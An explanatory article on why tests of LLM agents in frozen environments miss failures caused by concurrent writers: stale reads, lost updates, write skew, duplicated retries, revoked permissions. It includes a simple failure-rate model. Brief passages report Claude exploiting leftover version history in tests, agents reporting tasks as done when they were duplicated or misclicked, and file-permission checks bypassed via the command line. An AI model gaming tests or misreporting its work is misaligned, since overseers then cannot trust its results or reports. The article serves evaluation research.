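# Evaluating LLM agents on live systems that other people and programs also change

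## Background: agents, test environments and other writers

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task by reading and changing a software environment through tool calls over several steps. Companies run such agents on customer records, bookings, servers and source code. They usually have the agent tested first, but in most published tests only the agent changes the environment during the run. In a working database, colleagues, customers and other programs usually change the same records while the agent works. A person or program that does this is a concurrent writer. Researchers disagree about how well scores from tests without concurrent writers predict an agent's performance with them, and about what testers should do if the scores predict it poorly.

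### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program called the harness, which gives it a list of functions called tools. To call a tool, the model writes the function's name and arguments, for instance to look up an order. The harness runs the function and appends the result to the context, the text the model reads to produce its next step. That step may be another tool call or a message to the user, and the loop continues until the agent stops.

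Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, put the loop in the usual notation. At time $t$ the environment has a state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which shows only part of that state, and picks an action $a_t$ in the light of its instruction $i$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i)$$

Here $\pi$, the policy, assigns a probability to each possible action. Most agents also need to remember earlier observations, which an LLM agent keeps in its context.

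Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent*, their study of several agents working on one system, that an agent can see or change things outside its context only through tool calls. Between calls, it can't see what happens in the system. A value it has read stays in the context unchanged, and the model keeps reasoning from that value even after the stored one changes, unless the harness triggers a fresh read or inserts a notice of the change.

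Calls that change the state are writes, and they come in two forms. A blind write sets a value regardless of the current one, as when the agent overwrites a configuration key. A read-modify-write builds on what is already there, as when the agent appends an entry to a list. Repeating a blind write does no harm, but repeating an append leaves two entries. Lyu and colleagues observe that an agent working alone never notices the difference, but when there are other writers, it helps determine whether anyone can repair a write that landed in the wrong order.

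### How a test runs

The tester loads a starting state, gives the agent a task, lets it act until it stops, compares the final state with the expected one, and then resets everything for the next run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-calling tests, models a task as a user query $q$, an initial state $s_0$, a set of tools and an expected outcome $o^*$. The run produces a trajectory $\tau$, the record of calls, state changes and replies, which an evaluator marks as a pass or a fail, $y = \mathcal{E}(\tau)$. This method depends on the assumption that the evaluator agrees with an expert who reads the whole trajectory, which the audit writes as $\mathcal{E}(\tau) = \mathcal{H}(\tau)$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the expert's judgement.

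The grader is the procedure that decides whether a run succeeded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also recommends a reset to a clean environment before each run, because leftovers from earlier runs distort the result. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous attempts.

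A well-known test of this type is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tasks for a fictional shop and a fictional airline. The shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent cannot look at the database directly, but has seven tools that write to it and eight that do not. A second language model plays the customer. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both savings. The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order. To complete the task correctly, the agent must return the bottle, make no other writes, and mention both 54.04 and 41.64 in its replies.

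Yao and colleagues revised every instruction until it allowed only one possible final database, and they ran an agent more than 40 times on each shop task to look for ambiguities. This allows a very simple grader, which checks that the final database is identical to the expected one and that the agent's replies contain the required information. They concede that a run can pass and still be wrong, for example if the agent issues a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

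*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this final-state evaluation, in which any sequence of calls counts as correct if it ends in a state equivalent to the target. Many benchmarks use variations of this method. *WorkBench* (2024), a set of office tasks with 26 tools, requires all five of its databases to match the expected result and ignores the path the agent took, so an agent can make mistakes and still pass if it corrects them. AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, runs unit tests on the final state and, according to *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), also checks for unexpected changes. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) accepts any of a set of final states, as long as the agent has preserved the existing state that matters. Models still fail some tests of this kind. On the 323 state-changing tasks of *E-Bench* (2026), which grades by the differences between database states, the best of 11 models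 averaged 73.8% over three attempts.

### Who may change the state

A static dataset has no state to change. To build one, people perform a task while software records what they see and do. The tester then checks whether the model predicts the recorded actions. Early tests of tool use were similar. According to *LOGIGEN* (2026), they checked whether the model produced one valid function call, and no later step depended on the call's effects. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they penalize good work that differs from the recording, which contains only one route to the goal when there may be several. Sager and colleagues cite a web agent that scored 12% against recorded actions and 36% when human evaluators judged it on the actual websites.

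τ-bench, WorkBench and E-Bench are frozen environments: interactive sandboxes that start from a fixed state and that only the tested agent changes. The agent's own writes have real effects inside the sandbox, so a mistake at step three can spoil step nine. The machinery becomes part of the test as well. In another engineering post Anthropic reported a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and the least generously resourced set-ups of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks. "Frozen" therefore describes one thing only, the absence of anybody else. In τ-bench, if the agent reads an order and thinks for an hour, the order will be just as it was.

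Some tests are borderline cases. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training tool-using agents, notes that only the agent can interact with the database in τ-bench, whereas in the telecom tasks of its successor, τ²-bench, the simulated customer can call tools too. These tasks therefore have two writers, but the agent and customer take turns, so the customer makes changes during its own turn and the agent usually has reason to expect them.

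In a simulated environment with scripted changes, the test's designers schedule events that occur while the agent works. The most developed example is Gaia2 (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a smartphone with twelve apps and 101 tools. Each scenario has an initial state and a schedule of events, some set for a fixed time and others triggered by earlier events. One task tells the agent to arrange a property viewing with a friend, and to update the calendar if she writes back with another time or place. Simulated time runs while the model generates text, so her message may arrive before a slow model has finished generating. Designers can also add noise in the form of random events, such as new emails or new products in a shop. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform Gaia2 runs on, gives a default rate of ten random events a minute.

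Froger and colleagues write that most earlier benchmarks change only when the agent acts. This is true of the field in general, though a little too strong for τ²-bench's telecom tasks. The noise they add is mild in one respect, because it is designed to leave the correct solution unchanged. For example, a stray email clutters the inbox but doesn't alter the record that the agent is about to edit.

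A live system is a running system whose state other people or programs change while the agent works. Nobody has scripted these changes, and often nobody can rewind them, because production databases and active server clusters cannot be copied for each agent and merged back afterwards. In their survey, Sager and colleagues report that researchers mostly assume a static environment, while users' actual environments are dynamic because background processes, user actions and updates change the state independently of the agent. The assumption has even affected the choice of tasks. MiniWoB++, an old collection of small web exercises, now has 100 tasks and leaves out four that violate it. The survey still classes actual environments as single-agent, and a footnote gives the premise that the user hands over control and does not intervene. That premise is plausible for one person's laptop, but much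 less so for an order database that a whole support department has open.

### The window

What another writer can do to an agent depends a good deal on the length of the window between the agent's reading a fact and its applying a write that depends on that fact. An ordinary program that reads a balance and writes it back may need a few milliseconds. An agent reasons about what it read, calls another tool, reasons about the result and perhaps consults a policy before it writes. In *Position*, a paper that urges designers of multi-agent systems to take concurrency seriously, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the difference between tool calls, which finish in milliseconds, and the model's inference between calls, which takes seconds to minutes. By the same reasoning, faster inference shortens the window.

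Conversation further lengthens the window between reading a fact and writing based on it, because an agent that must ask the customer to confirm a refund has to wait for a reply. Agents also search whole code repositories and list every object in a cluster, as Lyu and colleagues describe, so a single write may depend on many facts, each with its own window.

This example uses invented but unremarkable numbers to show the scale. Suppose an agent makes five model calls of eight seconds each between reading an account and writing to it. Its window is 40 seconds, which is 4,000 times as long as the window of a program that needs 10 milliseconds. Suppose also that other people write to that account at random moments, once an hour on average. The hit rate, the share of windows in which someone else makes at least one relevant write, is then $1 - e^{-40/3600}$, or about 1.1%. If the agent waits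 for a customer's answer and the window grows to ten minutes, the hit rate rises to about 15%. In a frozen environment, the hit rate is zero however long the window is.

### Transactions, versions and serial order

Database engineers have dealt with simultaneous writers for half a century, and three of their ideas recur in the debate about agents.

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database treats as a unit, so either all of its writes take effect or none do. The programmer chooses the transaction's isolation level, which determines how well the database shields it from others running at the same time. According to *SQL Access Patterns for Optimistic Concurrency Control* (2023), the database guarantees that it will either provide the chosen isolation or, if it can't, reject the transaction. This guarantee lasts only until the transaction ends. If the software runs each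 tool call as a separate transaction, the database protects the agent's read and its write individually, but other writers can still change the data during the minute the agent spends reasoning between them.

A version number is a counter that the software stores with a record and increases at every write. A program that read version 7 of an account can send that number along with its change. If the record has since reached version 8, the software can reject the change and let the program read again. Such a check is a commit guard, meaning that it runs on the write path (the software between the agent's tool call and the stored change) at the moment of writing and can refuse the change. Engineers call this kind of check optimistic because everyone works freely and conflicts are found at the end. The pessimistic alternative is a lock, which keeps others away from the record until its holder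 has finished. As Yang and colleagues note, neither suits agents especially well, because a lock blocks everybody else while the model reasons, and a refusal can waste minutes of that reasoning.

A concurrent run is serializable if its outcome matches that of running the same tasks one after another in at least one order. The 2023 paper on SQL gives an example in which two processes update the balance of one account and one of them withdraws 200. If the two are properly serialized, the final balance is 700. A run that ends with any other balance is not serializable, even if each process did exactly what its programmer intended.

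The SQL standard names its highest isolation level SERIALIZABLE and gives a table of three anomalies that this level must exclude. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* points out that many readers assume that ruling out those three is enough for serializability, although the standard separately requires "fully serializable execution".

### One account, two writers

A small example can illustrate most of the questions about concurrent writers. A shop keeps a credit balance for each customer. One customer, whose balance is 100, has complained about a damaged parcel, and an agent's task is to add a refund of 20. The agent has tools to read the account, the order and the refund policy, and one tool to write to the account. It first reads the account and finds a balance of 100. Then it reads the order to see what she paid, and the policy to see whether the damage qualifies.

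While the agent is reading the policy, a clerk in another office adds 50 to the same account to settle an older complaint. The clerk does not know about the agent, and nothing in the agent's context mentions the clerk. The agent concludes that the refund is due and calls the writing tool.

The description so far doesn't specify whether the shop's tool takes a new balance, which the agent must calculate, or an amount to add. It also doesn't specify whether the write path has a commit guard. A frozen test of the same task has no clerk, and the grader checks for a balance of 120, so an agent that reads 100 and writes 120 passes every time.

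## How other writers make an agent fail

Whether the customer in the shop example gets the right credit depends on the order of the steps and on what the writing tool does with its argument. Many of the failures that other writers cause are like this. Everyone acts sensibly and every call succeeds, but the steps interleave in a way that makes the result wrong. Database engineers described most of these failures long ago. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) adapts several of them to LLM agents and defines each one formally.

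### The stale read

An agent makes a stale read when it acts on a value that has changed since it read it. Khan gives the example of a travel-booking system in which several agents share a trip record:

1. The flight agent reads the trip date, 14 June.
2. It spends several seconds drafting the reservation.
3. Meanwhile the traveller, through another agent, moves the trip to 21 June.
4. The flight agent books a seat for 14 June.

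The airline accepts the booking because 14 June is a valid date. The confirmation matches everything in the agent's context, which still contains the old date.

Khan's definition compares an operation $i$ by one agent with an operation $j$ by another. A stale read of an item $c$ occurs when

$$r_i < w_j < w_i \quad \text{and} \quad v_i(c) \neq v_j(c)$$

Here $r_i$ is when $i$ reads, $w_i$ and $w_j$ are when the two operations write, $v_i(c)$ is the value that $i$ read, and $v_j(c)$ is the value that $j$ wrote. The second condition excludes cases where $j$ writes the same value again. However, a read still counts as stale if the new value wouldn't change the agent's decision. Khan measured how often it would have, and found rates from 0% for an agent whose work did not depend on the value to 100% for an agent whose job was to assess it.

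Khan also looked for stale reads in sessions with a real model, GPT-4o. In one set-up, a first agent reported a problem, a second set its priority and a third resolved it, and 35 of 100 sessions contained a stale read. The design of two other set-ups more or less fixed their rates, which were 100% when both agents had to read a document before either could edit it and 1% when the agents worked strictly in turn. Khan does not offer any of the three figures as an estimate for production systems.

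Sometimes an error does appear, but later and somewhere else. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reads utils.py and writes new code that calls the function f_A. Meanwhile, a second agent renames f_A to func_A. The first agent saves its file without an error, but the program crashes when someone runs it. The crash message refers to a name that doesn't exist, so a developer could easily conclude that the model made the function up.

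### The lost update

Suppose the shop's tool takes a new balance, which the agent has to calculate.

| Step | Agent | Clerk | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | reads the refund policy | reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | | writes 150 | 150 |
| 4 | writes 120 | | 120 |

The balance should be 170 but is 120, so the customer has lost the 50 that the clerk added. The tool reports success, and even an agent that rereads the account finds the 120 it expected. If the tool instead took an amount to add, and the database did the addition in one step, the balance would be correct whichever update ran first.

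A lost update starts with a stale read but does more damage, because it also destroys someone else's work. It is easy to produce. In a small controlled test, *S-Bus* (2026) had four agents write to one shared key at the same time under a last-write-wins rule, and all 20 trials ended in silent overwrites. The test was designed to make writers collide, so it doesn't measure how often they collide in practice. Khan also reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, starting from an open bug report and the project's regression test.

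Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, found the same fault by accident while stress-testing a gateway, a program that forwards requests to several model providers. Two processes serving one session would each read the conversation history, add a turn, call the model and write the history back. The slower one erased the faster one's turn, yet every request returned the standard HTTP success code. Their measure of preserved continuity fell from nearly perfect with five simultaneous sessions to about 28% with 100. The fault was in their own test harness, but any gateway that keeps a shared history without locks could have it.

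Coding agents can overwrite each other's edits to a shared file. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2027) describes a job in which several agents remove an old feature from the web framework Django. Two of the agents work on separate parts of the code but both edit the same test file, and one version replaces the other. The tests still pass, because they now run with the wrong set-up or skip what they should have covered. When Mraz and colleagues ran this job with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, agents overwrote each other's work when they ran in parallel with only the order of tasks enforced, but not when they ran one at a time.

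Today's coding agents offer little general protection against failures caused by other writers. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked in deployed agents for counterparts to 116 operating-system mechanisms. They found 65 missing, including transactions.

### Write skew

Two writers can also break something without touching the same item. Each reads what the other is about to change, and each writes somewhere else. Mraz and colleagues take their example from the same Django job, where providing_args is the feature that has to go:

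1. A refactoring agent searches the code for uses of providing_args and finds none.
2. A debugging agent reads the definition of providing_args and sees that it exists.
3. The refactoring agent deletes the definition.
4. The debugging agent adds a line that uses it, in a different file.

Both writes succeed, and version control merges them without a conflict because they change different lines. The code now refers to a definition that no longer exists. The run is not serializable, because running the agents one after the other, in either order, could not have produced this result. If the debugging agent had finished first, the refactoring agent's search would have found a use and it would have kept the definition. If the refactoring agent had finished first, the debugging agent would have found no definition to refer to.

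A commit guard that compares the version of the file being written would let both changes through, since nobody else had changed either file. To catch the problem, a guard would need a record of everything each agent had read, including searches that returned nothing. Databases have the same difficulty with queries that select records by a condition, and Mraz and colleagues suggest treating an agent's searches the way databases treat these queries.

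Their write-skew case is a thought experiment. The failures they measured in the Django job were overwriting and broken dependencies, such as an agent using an attribute that an earlier task had already deleted.

### Reading a half-finished change

People and programs often make one change in several steps, and an agent may read in between. Suppose that the clerk, not knowing about the agent, takes up the same complaint about the damaged parcel:

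1. The clerk marks the refund as approved on the order.
2. The agent reads the order, sees the approval, reads the account and finds 100 with no recent credit.
3. The clerk adds 20 to the account, which now holds 120.
4. The agent concludes that the approved refund is still outstanding and adds 20, which makes 140.

Everything the agent read was true at the time. A tool that adds an amount would not prevent this error, because the second addition is itself the mistake. If the clerk's program had made both changes in one transaction, the agent would have seen both or neither, but this is hard to do when the order and the account are in separate systems.

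Mraz and colleagues call the equivalent in agent teams premature consumption, where one agent reads another's output before it is finished. This happened more often as more agents worked in parallel. They ran only four coding tasks, five times each, and the effect on the result varied. In the easiest task, later agents repaired the earlier faults, and the run finished up to 2.4 times as fast. The instructions for that task already included the dependencies that mattered.

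Another writer can also undo a change that looked finished. Khan tested this with supervisor agents that could retract a plan after others had started to rely on it. Models from three families retracted plans in 0%, 15.5% and 44.5% of sessions. Without protection, all 120 sessions with a retraction ended with work still in place that depended on a retracted plan.

### Repeating an action that already succeeded

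Sometimes the conflicting write comes from the agent's own earlier request. Suppose the agent asks the shop's service to add 20 to a customer's balance of 100. The service does so, but its reply gets lost and the harness reports a timeout. The agent tries again, the service adds another 20, and the customer has 140 instead of 120.

Unlike the failures above, this one begins with an error message, and the agent can't tell from it whether the service never received the request, has already carried it out, or is about to. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services, with a ledger that recorded every effect. When only the reply was lost, the six frontier models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the original request was delayed and landed 90 seconds after it was sent, an agent could check the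 account, see no change, and reasonably retry, only for both requests to go through. The same six models repeated the action in 56% of these runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

Li proves that checking cannot guarantee that an agent completes a task after a timeout without repeating the action. The proof compares a case in which the request never executes with one in which it executes $\delta$ seconds after the timeout. Until the effect becomes visible, every read returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must resend the request within some time $T$. If reads lag behind writes by $\lambda$ seconds and $\delta > T + \lambda$, the agent will also resend in the second case, and the action will happen twice. The proof assumes that the service cannot recognize a repeated request and that the agent knows no upper limit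 on the delay, because an agent that knew the limit could wait until it passed.

In all 123 runs where agents waited at least a minute before resending, they created a duplicate. Nearly all of these runs involved services whose listings lag by a documented time. The agents counted that time from the error, but they should have counted it from when the request landed, which they didn't know. Agents that had no way to check usually asked a human operator instead, so they duplicated only 13% of such writes, compared with 28% to 31% where a check was possible.

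A network may also deliver one request twice and return an ordinary success, so the agent has no reason to check for a duplicate. In Li's tests, this produced duplicates in 74% of the frontier models' runs. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of all runs with a duplicate.

Many services let the caller attach an idempotency key to a request so that the service can recognize a repeat and ignore it. This works only if the agent sends the same key when it retries. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time, so this part of the problem does depend on the model.

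### A permission revoked after the check

Security engineers speak of time-of-check to time-of-use when a fact changes between a program's checking it and relying on it. The textbook case is a file permission. In the shop it might go like this:

1. The agent reads that it may issue refunds of up to 50.
2. A manager suspends all refunds on the account because of suspected fraud.
3. The agent issues the refund.

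If the tool that issues refunds checks permissions when it writes, a refund that is no longer allowed fails and the tool returns an error with the reason. But when the refund limit is only in a policy document that the agent read a minute earlier, the refund goes through without an error.

Even a check built into a tool may not cover other ways to take the same action. Li, Huang and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that access checks were attached to individual tools. An agent could write to a file through the command line after the file tool had blocked the write. An administrator who withdraws a permission from one tool may therefore leave the same action available through another.

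Researchers have shown the timing problem mainly by constructing cases in which it occurs. In Khan's closest example, an agent picks a tool from a list, but someone removes the tool before the agent calls it. A model checker, which searches all possible orders of events in a small system, found the failure in four states, and scripted runs reproduced it. Neither method used a language model. The agent would normally get an error because the tool no longer exists, so this case is milder than a refund that goes through.

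### Effects in the wrong order

An agent may request several actions in one step, such as changing an order's delivery address and then dispatching the parcel. If the harness runs the two calls in parallel, the dispatch may finish first, and the parcel goes to the old address. Both calls still return success, and the order record shows the new address and the status "dispatched", as the agent intended.

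Khan's definition requires the system to apply at least two writes in a different order from the one in which the agent issued them. The formal example needs only one agent, because the software that runs the calls can cause the failure by itself. Khan also shows the reordering in ToolNode, the part of the LangGraph framework that runs tool calls, but does not report how often it happens in ordinary use.

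Messages between agents can also arrive too late. Yang and colleagues describe a team in which one agent announces a plan and another sends a correction, but a third has already started on the original plan when the correction arrives. Each message is accurate about what its sender wanted, but the team still carries out the wrong plan.

### A lock left held

If the clerk's program locks the customer's account and then crashes, the lock may remain. The agent tries to write, gets an error that the account is busy, waits, and gets the same error however often it retries. The error suggests a short delay, but the lock will not clear by itself.

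Pandey and Singh found a similar fault in a bug report for LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. LiteLLM counted the requests in progress for each customer key and refused new ones above a limit. When a model provider failed, the error-handling code could skip the step that lowered the count. Each time this happened, the count stayed one too high permanently, until the gateway rejected every request for that key even though none was running. An expiry time on the count would have fixed it. This fault occurred in production software, but nobody has measured how agents behave when they run into one like it.

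Agents may also leave locks behind. Li, Huang and colleagues found that stopping a background task could stop only a wrapper around it, so the agent would report the task as stopped while the process kept running. The process would presumably keep any lock it held.

### Between the screenshot and the click

Some agents operate a desktop by taking a screenshot, working out where to click, and sending the coordinates to the operating system. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between the screenshot and the action with Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks on one virtual machine give only a rough figure, though Xu cites a similar range, 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, for agents on Android phones.

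If six seconds pass between an agent seeing a "Save" button and clicking it, a dialog can open or a colleague's edit can push the page down in that time, and the click lands on something else. The operating system can't detect the mistake because a click includes only a position, not the name of the intended button.

Xu studied deliberate interference. In some trials, the agent reported clicking the intended button when the click had gone elsewhere. The measured delay applies equally to accidental changes, but the success rates of deliberate attacks are weak evidence of how often accidents would occur.

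### Evidence from real models and from constructed cases

| Failure | What the agent sees at the time | How researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale read | Success | Real models (Khan) |
| Lost update | Success | Real models (Mraz and colleagues) and existing software (Khan) |
| Write skew | Success | Constructed example (Mraz and colleagues) |
| Half-finished change | Success | Real models (Mraz and colleagues) |
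| Repeated action | A timeout, or success if the network delivers twice | Real models on simulated services (Li) |
| Revoked permission | Success, or a refusal if the tool checks | Formal model and scripts, for a removed tool (Khan) |
| Wrong order | Success | Formal model and an existing framework (Khan) |
| Lock left held | A refusal | Production bug report (Pandey and Singh) |
| Changed screen | Usually nothing unusual | Real models, with deliberate changes (Xu) |

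Most of the experiments with real models staged the collision or injected the fault. They show that competent models fail in these ways, but not how often the necessary timing would occur in a given workplace.

### How outages and slow networks differ

Many tests already make tools fail on purpose by returning a "service unavailable" error, imposing a rate limit or renaming a field. These faults make work harder, but the agent knows that its action did not take effect. In Li's experiment, such explicit faults led to duplicates in only 0.4% of runs. Li also notes that earlier fault-injection tests score whether the agent completes the task and do not track whether a failed write took effect, so an agent could score very well on them and still overwrite the clerk's 50.

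Pandey and Singh distinguish loud failures, which set off ordinary monitoring, from silent ones, which do not. An outage is a loud failure. In one of their stress tests, a provider failed briefly and 100 agents all retried at the same fixed interval, overloading it again each time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, which engineers would notice. When two writers collide silently, the error rate stays at zero and response times look normal.

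A slow network may only delay a correct answer, but it also gives other writers more time to change data between the agent's read and its write. Some requests time out even though they succeeded, and the agent may repeat them. A test with slow tools and no other writers can reveal these repeated actions but not lost updates.

### Why these failures look like bad reasoning

A reviewer who sees only the agent's transcript can misdiagnose a lost update. The transcript contains a balance of 100, a refund of 20 and a new balance of 120, but the customer complains that 50 is missing. The clerk's credit of 50 isn't in the transcript, so the reviewer would probably conclude that the agent overlooked a credit. To find the real cause, the reviewer needs a record of everyone's reads and writes in order, which automatic trace checkers also use.

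Pandey and Singh noticed that conversation turns were vanishing only because their benchmark happened to measure how consistently a model kept to its assigned character, and those scores dropped under heavy load. They write that in production the same bug would look like a vague, intermittent decline in the model's quality, even though the model was answering reasonably given a history with missing turns.

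Researchers disagree about how many recorded agent failures are caused by other writers. Yang and colleagues cite MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, which attributes 36.9% of failures to misalignment between agents, and they trace this category to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan argues that the taxonomy records failures of thinking and coordination, and that concurrency failures are largely absent because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared state. Khan's reading seems safer, because a label such as "misalignment" doesn't show whether a value changed between a read and a write. Yang and colleagues themselves complain that current evaluations can't separate failures of capability from failures of concurrency.

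A better model helps when another look at the system would reveal a change, but much less when the change has yet to arrive. Mraz and colleagues claim that a better model would not have prevented the failures in their Django example, since each agent acted correctly on its own, but their measurements only partly support this. With Haiku as the planner, the anomaly rate was similar whether Haiku or Opus did the work. Opus as the planner led to fewer anomalies because its plans were sturdier and had fewer steps. In Li's main comparison, the two weaker models repeated the action after a lost reply in 18% of runs, against 0.5% for the frontier models, and the difference came from checking first.

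## The case that frozen tests understate failure

Lost updates, stale reads and write skew all need two writers. A frozen test has only one, the agent, so it can't produce any of these failures, however many tasks it contains. Running it more often only gives a more precise estimate of how often the agent fails when nothing else is changing the system.

Few people would dispute any of that, but it is harder to establish that other people's writes on live systems fall within the window often enough, and do enough harm, to raise the failure rate noticeably.

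Yang and colleagues make this claim about systems in which several agents share files, messages or memory. Their main reason is that inference takes a long time, so the shared data can change between when an agent reads it and when it acts. They add that as a team grows, a conflict becomes almost certain, however good the model is. They accept that the risk is lower when agents work on separate inputs, and that reasoning or planning may be the bottleneck in those cases.

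They also object that an overall success rate hides such failures. They write that a system that succeeds 70% of the time may fail 20% of the time because of stale reads alone. These numbers are hypothetical, and the example fits tests with several agents better than frozen ones, because stale reads can lower the score when agents share files. Stale reads never happen in a frozen test, so its score is too high.

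### A simple model of the gap

The earlier hit-rate calculation has a general form. If other people's relevant writes arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per minute, and the agent's window lasts $W$ minutes, the hit rate is

$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda W}$$

Three more quantities turn the hit rate into a failure rate. $F_0$ is the agent's failure rate in a frozen test. $h$ is the probability that a hit is an invalidating change, which makes the agent's pending action wrong, rather than a benign change, which leaves it right. $r$ is the probability that the agent or the write path catches an invalidating change and the task still ends correctly. The failure rate on the live system is

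$$F = F_0 + (1 - F_0)\,p\,h\,(1 - r)$$

The second term covers runs that would have succeeded in a frozen test but fail because someone else's change made the action wrong and nothing caught the error. In a frozen test $p$ is zero, so $F = F_0$.

Some illustrative inputs give a sense of scale. Let others make one relevant write every ten minutes ($\lambda = 0.1$), and let the window last ten minutes. Let 30% of hits invalidate the action, let the agent or the write path catch half of those, and let the agent fail 10% of frozen tasks. Then $p$ is about 0.63 and

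$$F \approx 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.63 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.185$$

The agent fails nearly twice as often on the live system as on the frozen test. If the window lasts only half a minute, $p$ falls to about 0.05 and the live failure rate to 10.7%, which a test of a few hundred tasks could hardly distinguish from 10%. If it lasts an hour, nearly every run encounters an outside change, and the failure rate levels off at about 23.5%.

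The hit rate depends only on the product of $\lambda$ and $W$. A half-minute window on a record that others change twice a minute therefore has the same hit rate as a ten-minute window on a record that they change every ten minutes. So a fast agent can still have a high hit rate on a busy inventory count, while a slow agent may have a low one on a customer's date of birth, which rarely changes.

The gap can also change which agent looks better. Suppose a slow agent fails 8% of frozen tasks and has a ten-minute window, while a fast one fails 10% and has a 30-second window. With the other inputs unchanged, the slow agent fails 16.7% of the time on the live system and the fast one fails 10.7%. If the slow agent uses some of its extra time to reread the record before it writes, its $r$ rises and its disadvantage shrinks.

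### Where the model is too simple

The formula for $p$ assumes that writes arrive independently of each other and of the agent's task, but real writes often come in bursts. If the bursts are unrelated to the agent's work, they produce fewer hits than the formula predicts, because several writes land in one window and none in the next. However, one event may set off both the agent and the other writers. A customer with a damaged parcel may message the agent and then phone the clerk, so the account is busiest when the agent is working on it. A company could estimate the write rate from its change logs, or from overlapping pull requests for code, but it should count the writes made during comparable tasks instead of taking a daily average.

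The model also applies $h$ only once to each window that contains a write, even if it contains several. If each write independently has a 30% chance of invalidating the action, a ten-minute window with one write on average contains at least one invalidating change with probability $1 - e^{-0.3}$, or 26%, compared with 19% under the simpler formula. Using the higher probability raises the live failure rate from 18.5% to 21.7%.

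Many tasks have more than one window. Ten separate half-minute windows, each with the same small risk, would raise the live failure rate to about 16.4%, so a long task may be unsafe even if each step is short.

A refusal counts towards $r$ only when the agent reads the record again and finishes the job. A commit guard that refuses the agent's write may save the clerk's 50, but if the agent then gives up, the customer doesn't get her refund and the task has still failed. For many companies a refused write does much less harm than a silent overwrite, and a single failure rate doesn't show this difference.

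Finally, in the model, any run that fails in the frozen test would also fail on the live system. This assumption rules out a negative gap, but it isn't always true.

### When the gap disappears or reverses

The gap disappears if any factor in the second term is zero. If nobody else has access to the record, $\lambda$ is zero. If one tool reads and writes in a single step, there is almost no window. In the shop, a tool that adds an amount instead of setting a balance makes the clerk's credit of 50 harmless, so $h$ is zero for that kind of change. A guard followed by a successful retry brings $r$ close to one.

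Other writers can also help. Suppose the agent misreads the refund policy and wrongly refuses the customer's 20, but a clerk handling the same complaint grants it. The balance ends at 120, as it should, although the agent alone would have failed. Let $g$ be the share of hits that rescue a run that would otherwise have failed. The difference between the live and frozen failure rates becomes

$$F - F_0 = p\,\big[(1 - F_0)\,h\,(1 - r) - F_0\,g\big]$$

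The hit rate multiplies the whole bracket, so a busier system makes the difference larger without changing its sign. With the earlier inputs, an agent that fails only 10% of frozen tasks fails more often on the live system even if every possible rescue happens, because it has few failing runs to rescue. An agent that fails 40% of frozen tasks fails less often on the live system once $g$ exceeds 22.5%. If colleagues rescued half of its failing runs that took a hit, its failure rate with the ten-minute window would drop from 40% to about 33%. The case that frozen tests understate failure is therefore strongest for agents that do well on them.

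Such a rescue is a success for the customer, but a company that wants to know how well the agent itself works might not count it as one.

### How often tasks contain a window

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), a security paper, examines how often agent tasks contain a window between reading and acting. Lilienthal and Hong built its benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, named after the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, from the tasks in AgentDojo. AgentDojo simulates a bank, a travel service, an office workspace and the chat program Slack, and supplies a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Lilienthal and Hong removed tasks with fewer than two calls, which have no such window, and tasks designed to test prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data an agent reads.

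That left 66 tasks. They went through the correct sequences by hand and marked a task as vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed it had not changed. They marked 56 of the 66.

No other person or program changed the system during the test, so the 56 are tasks in which a badly timed change could do harm. The count doesn't measure how often such a change would happen, and it leaves out the single-call tasks that have no window. Still, it suggests that tasks with a window are common, at least among those that take several steps.

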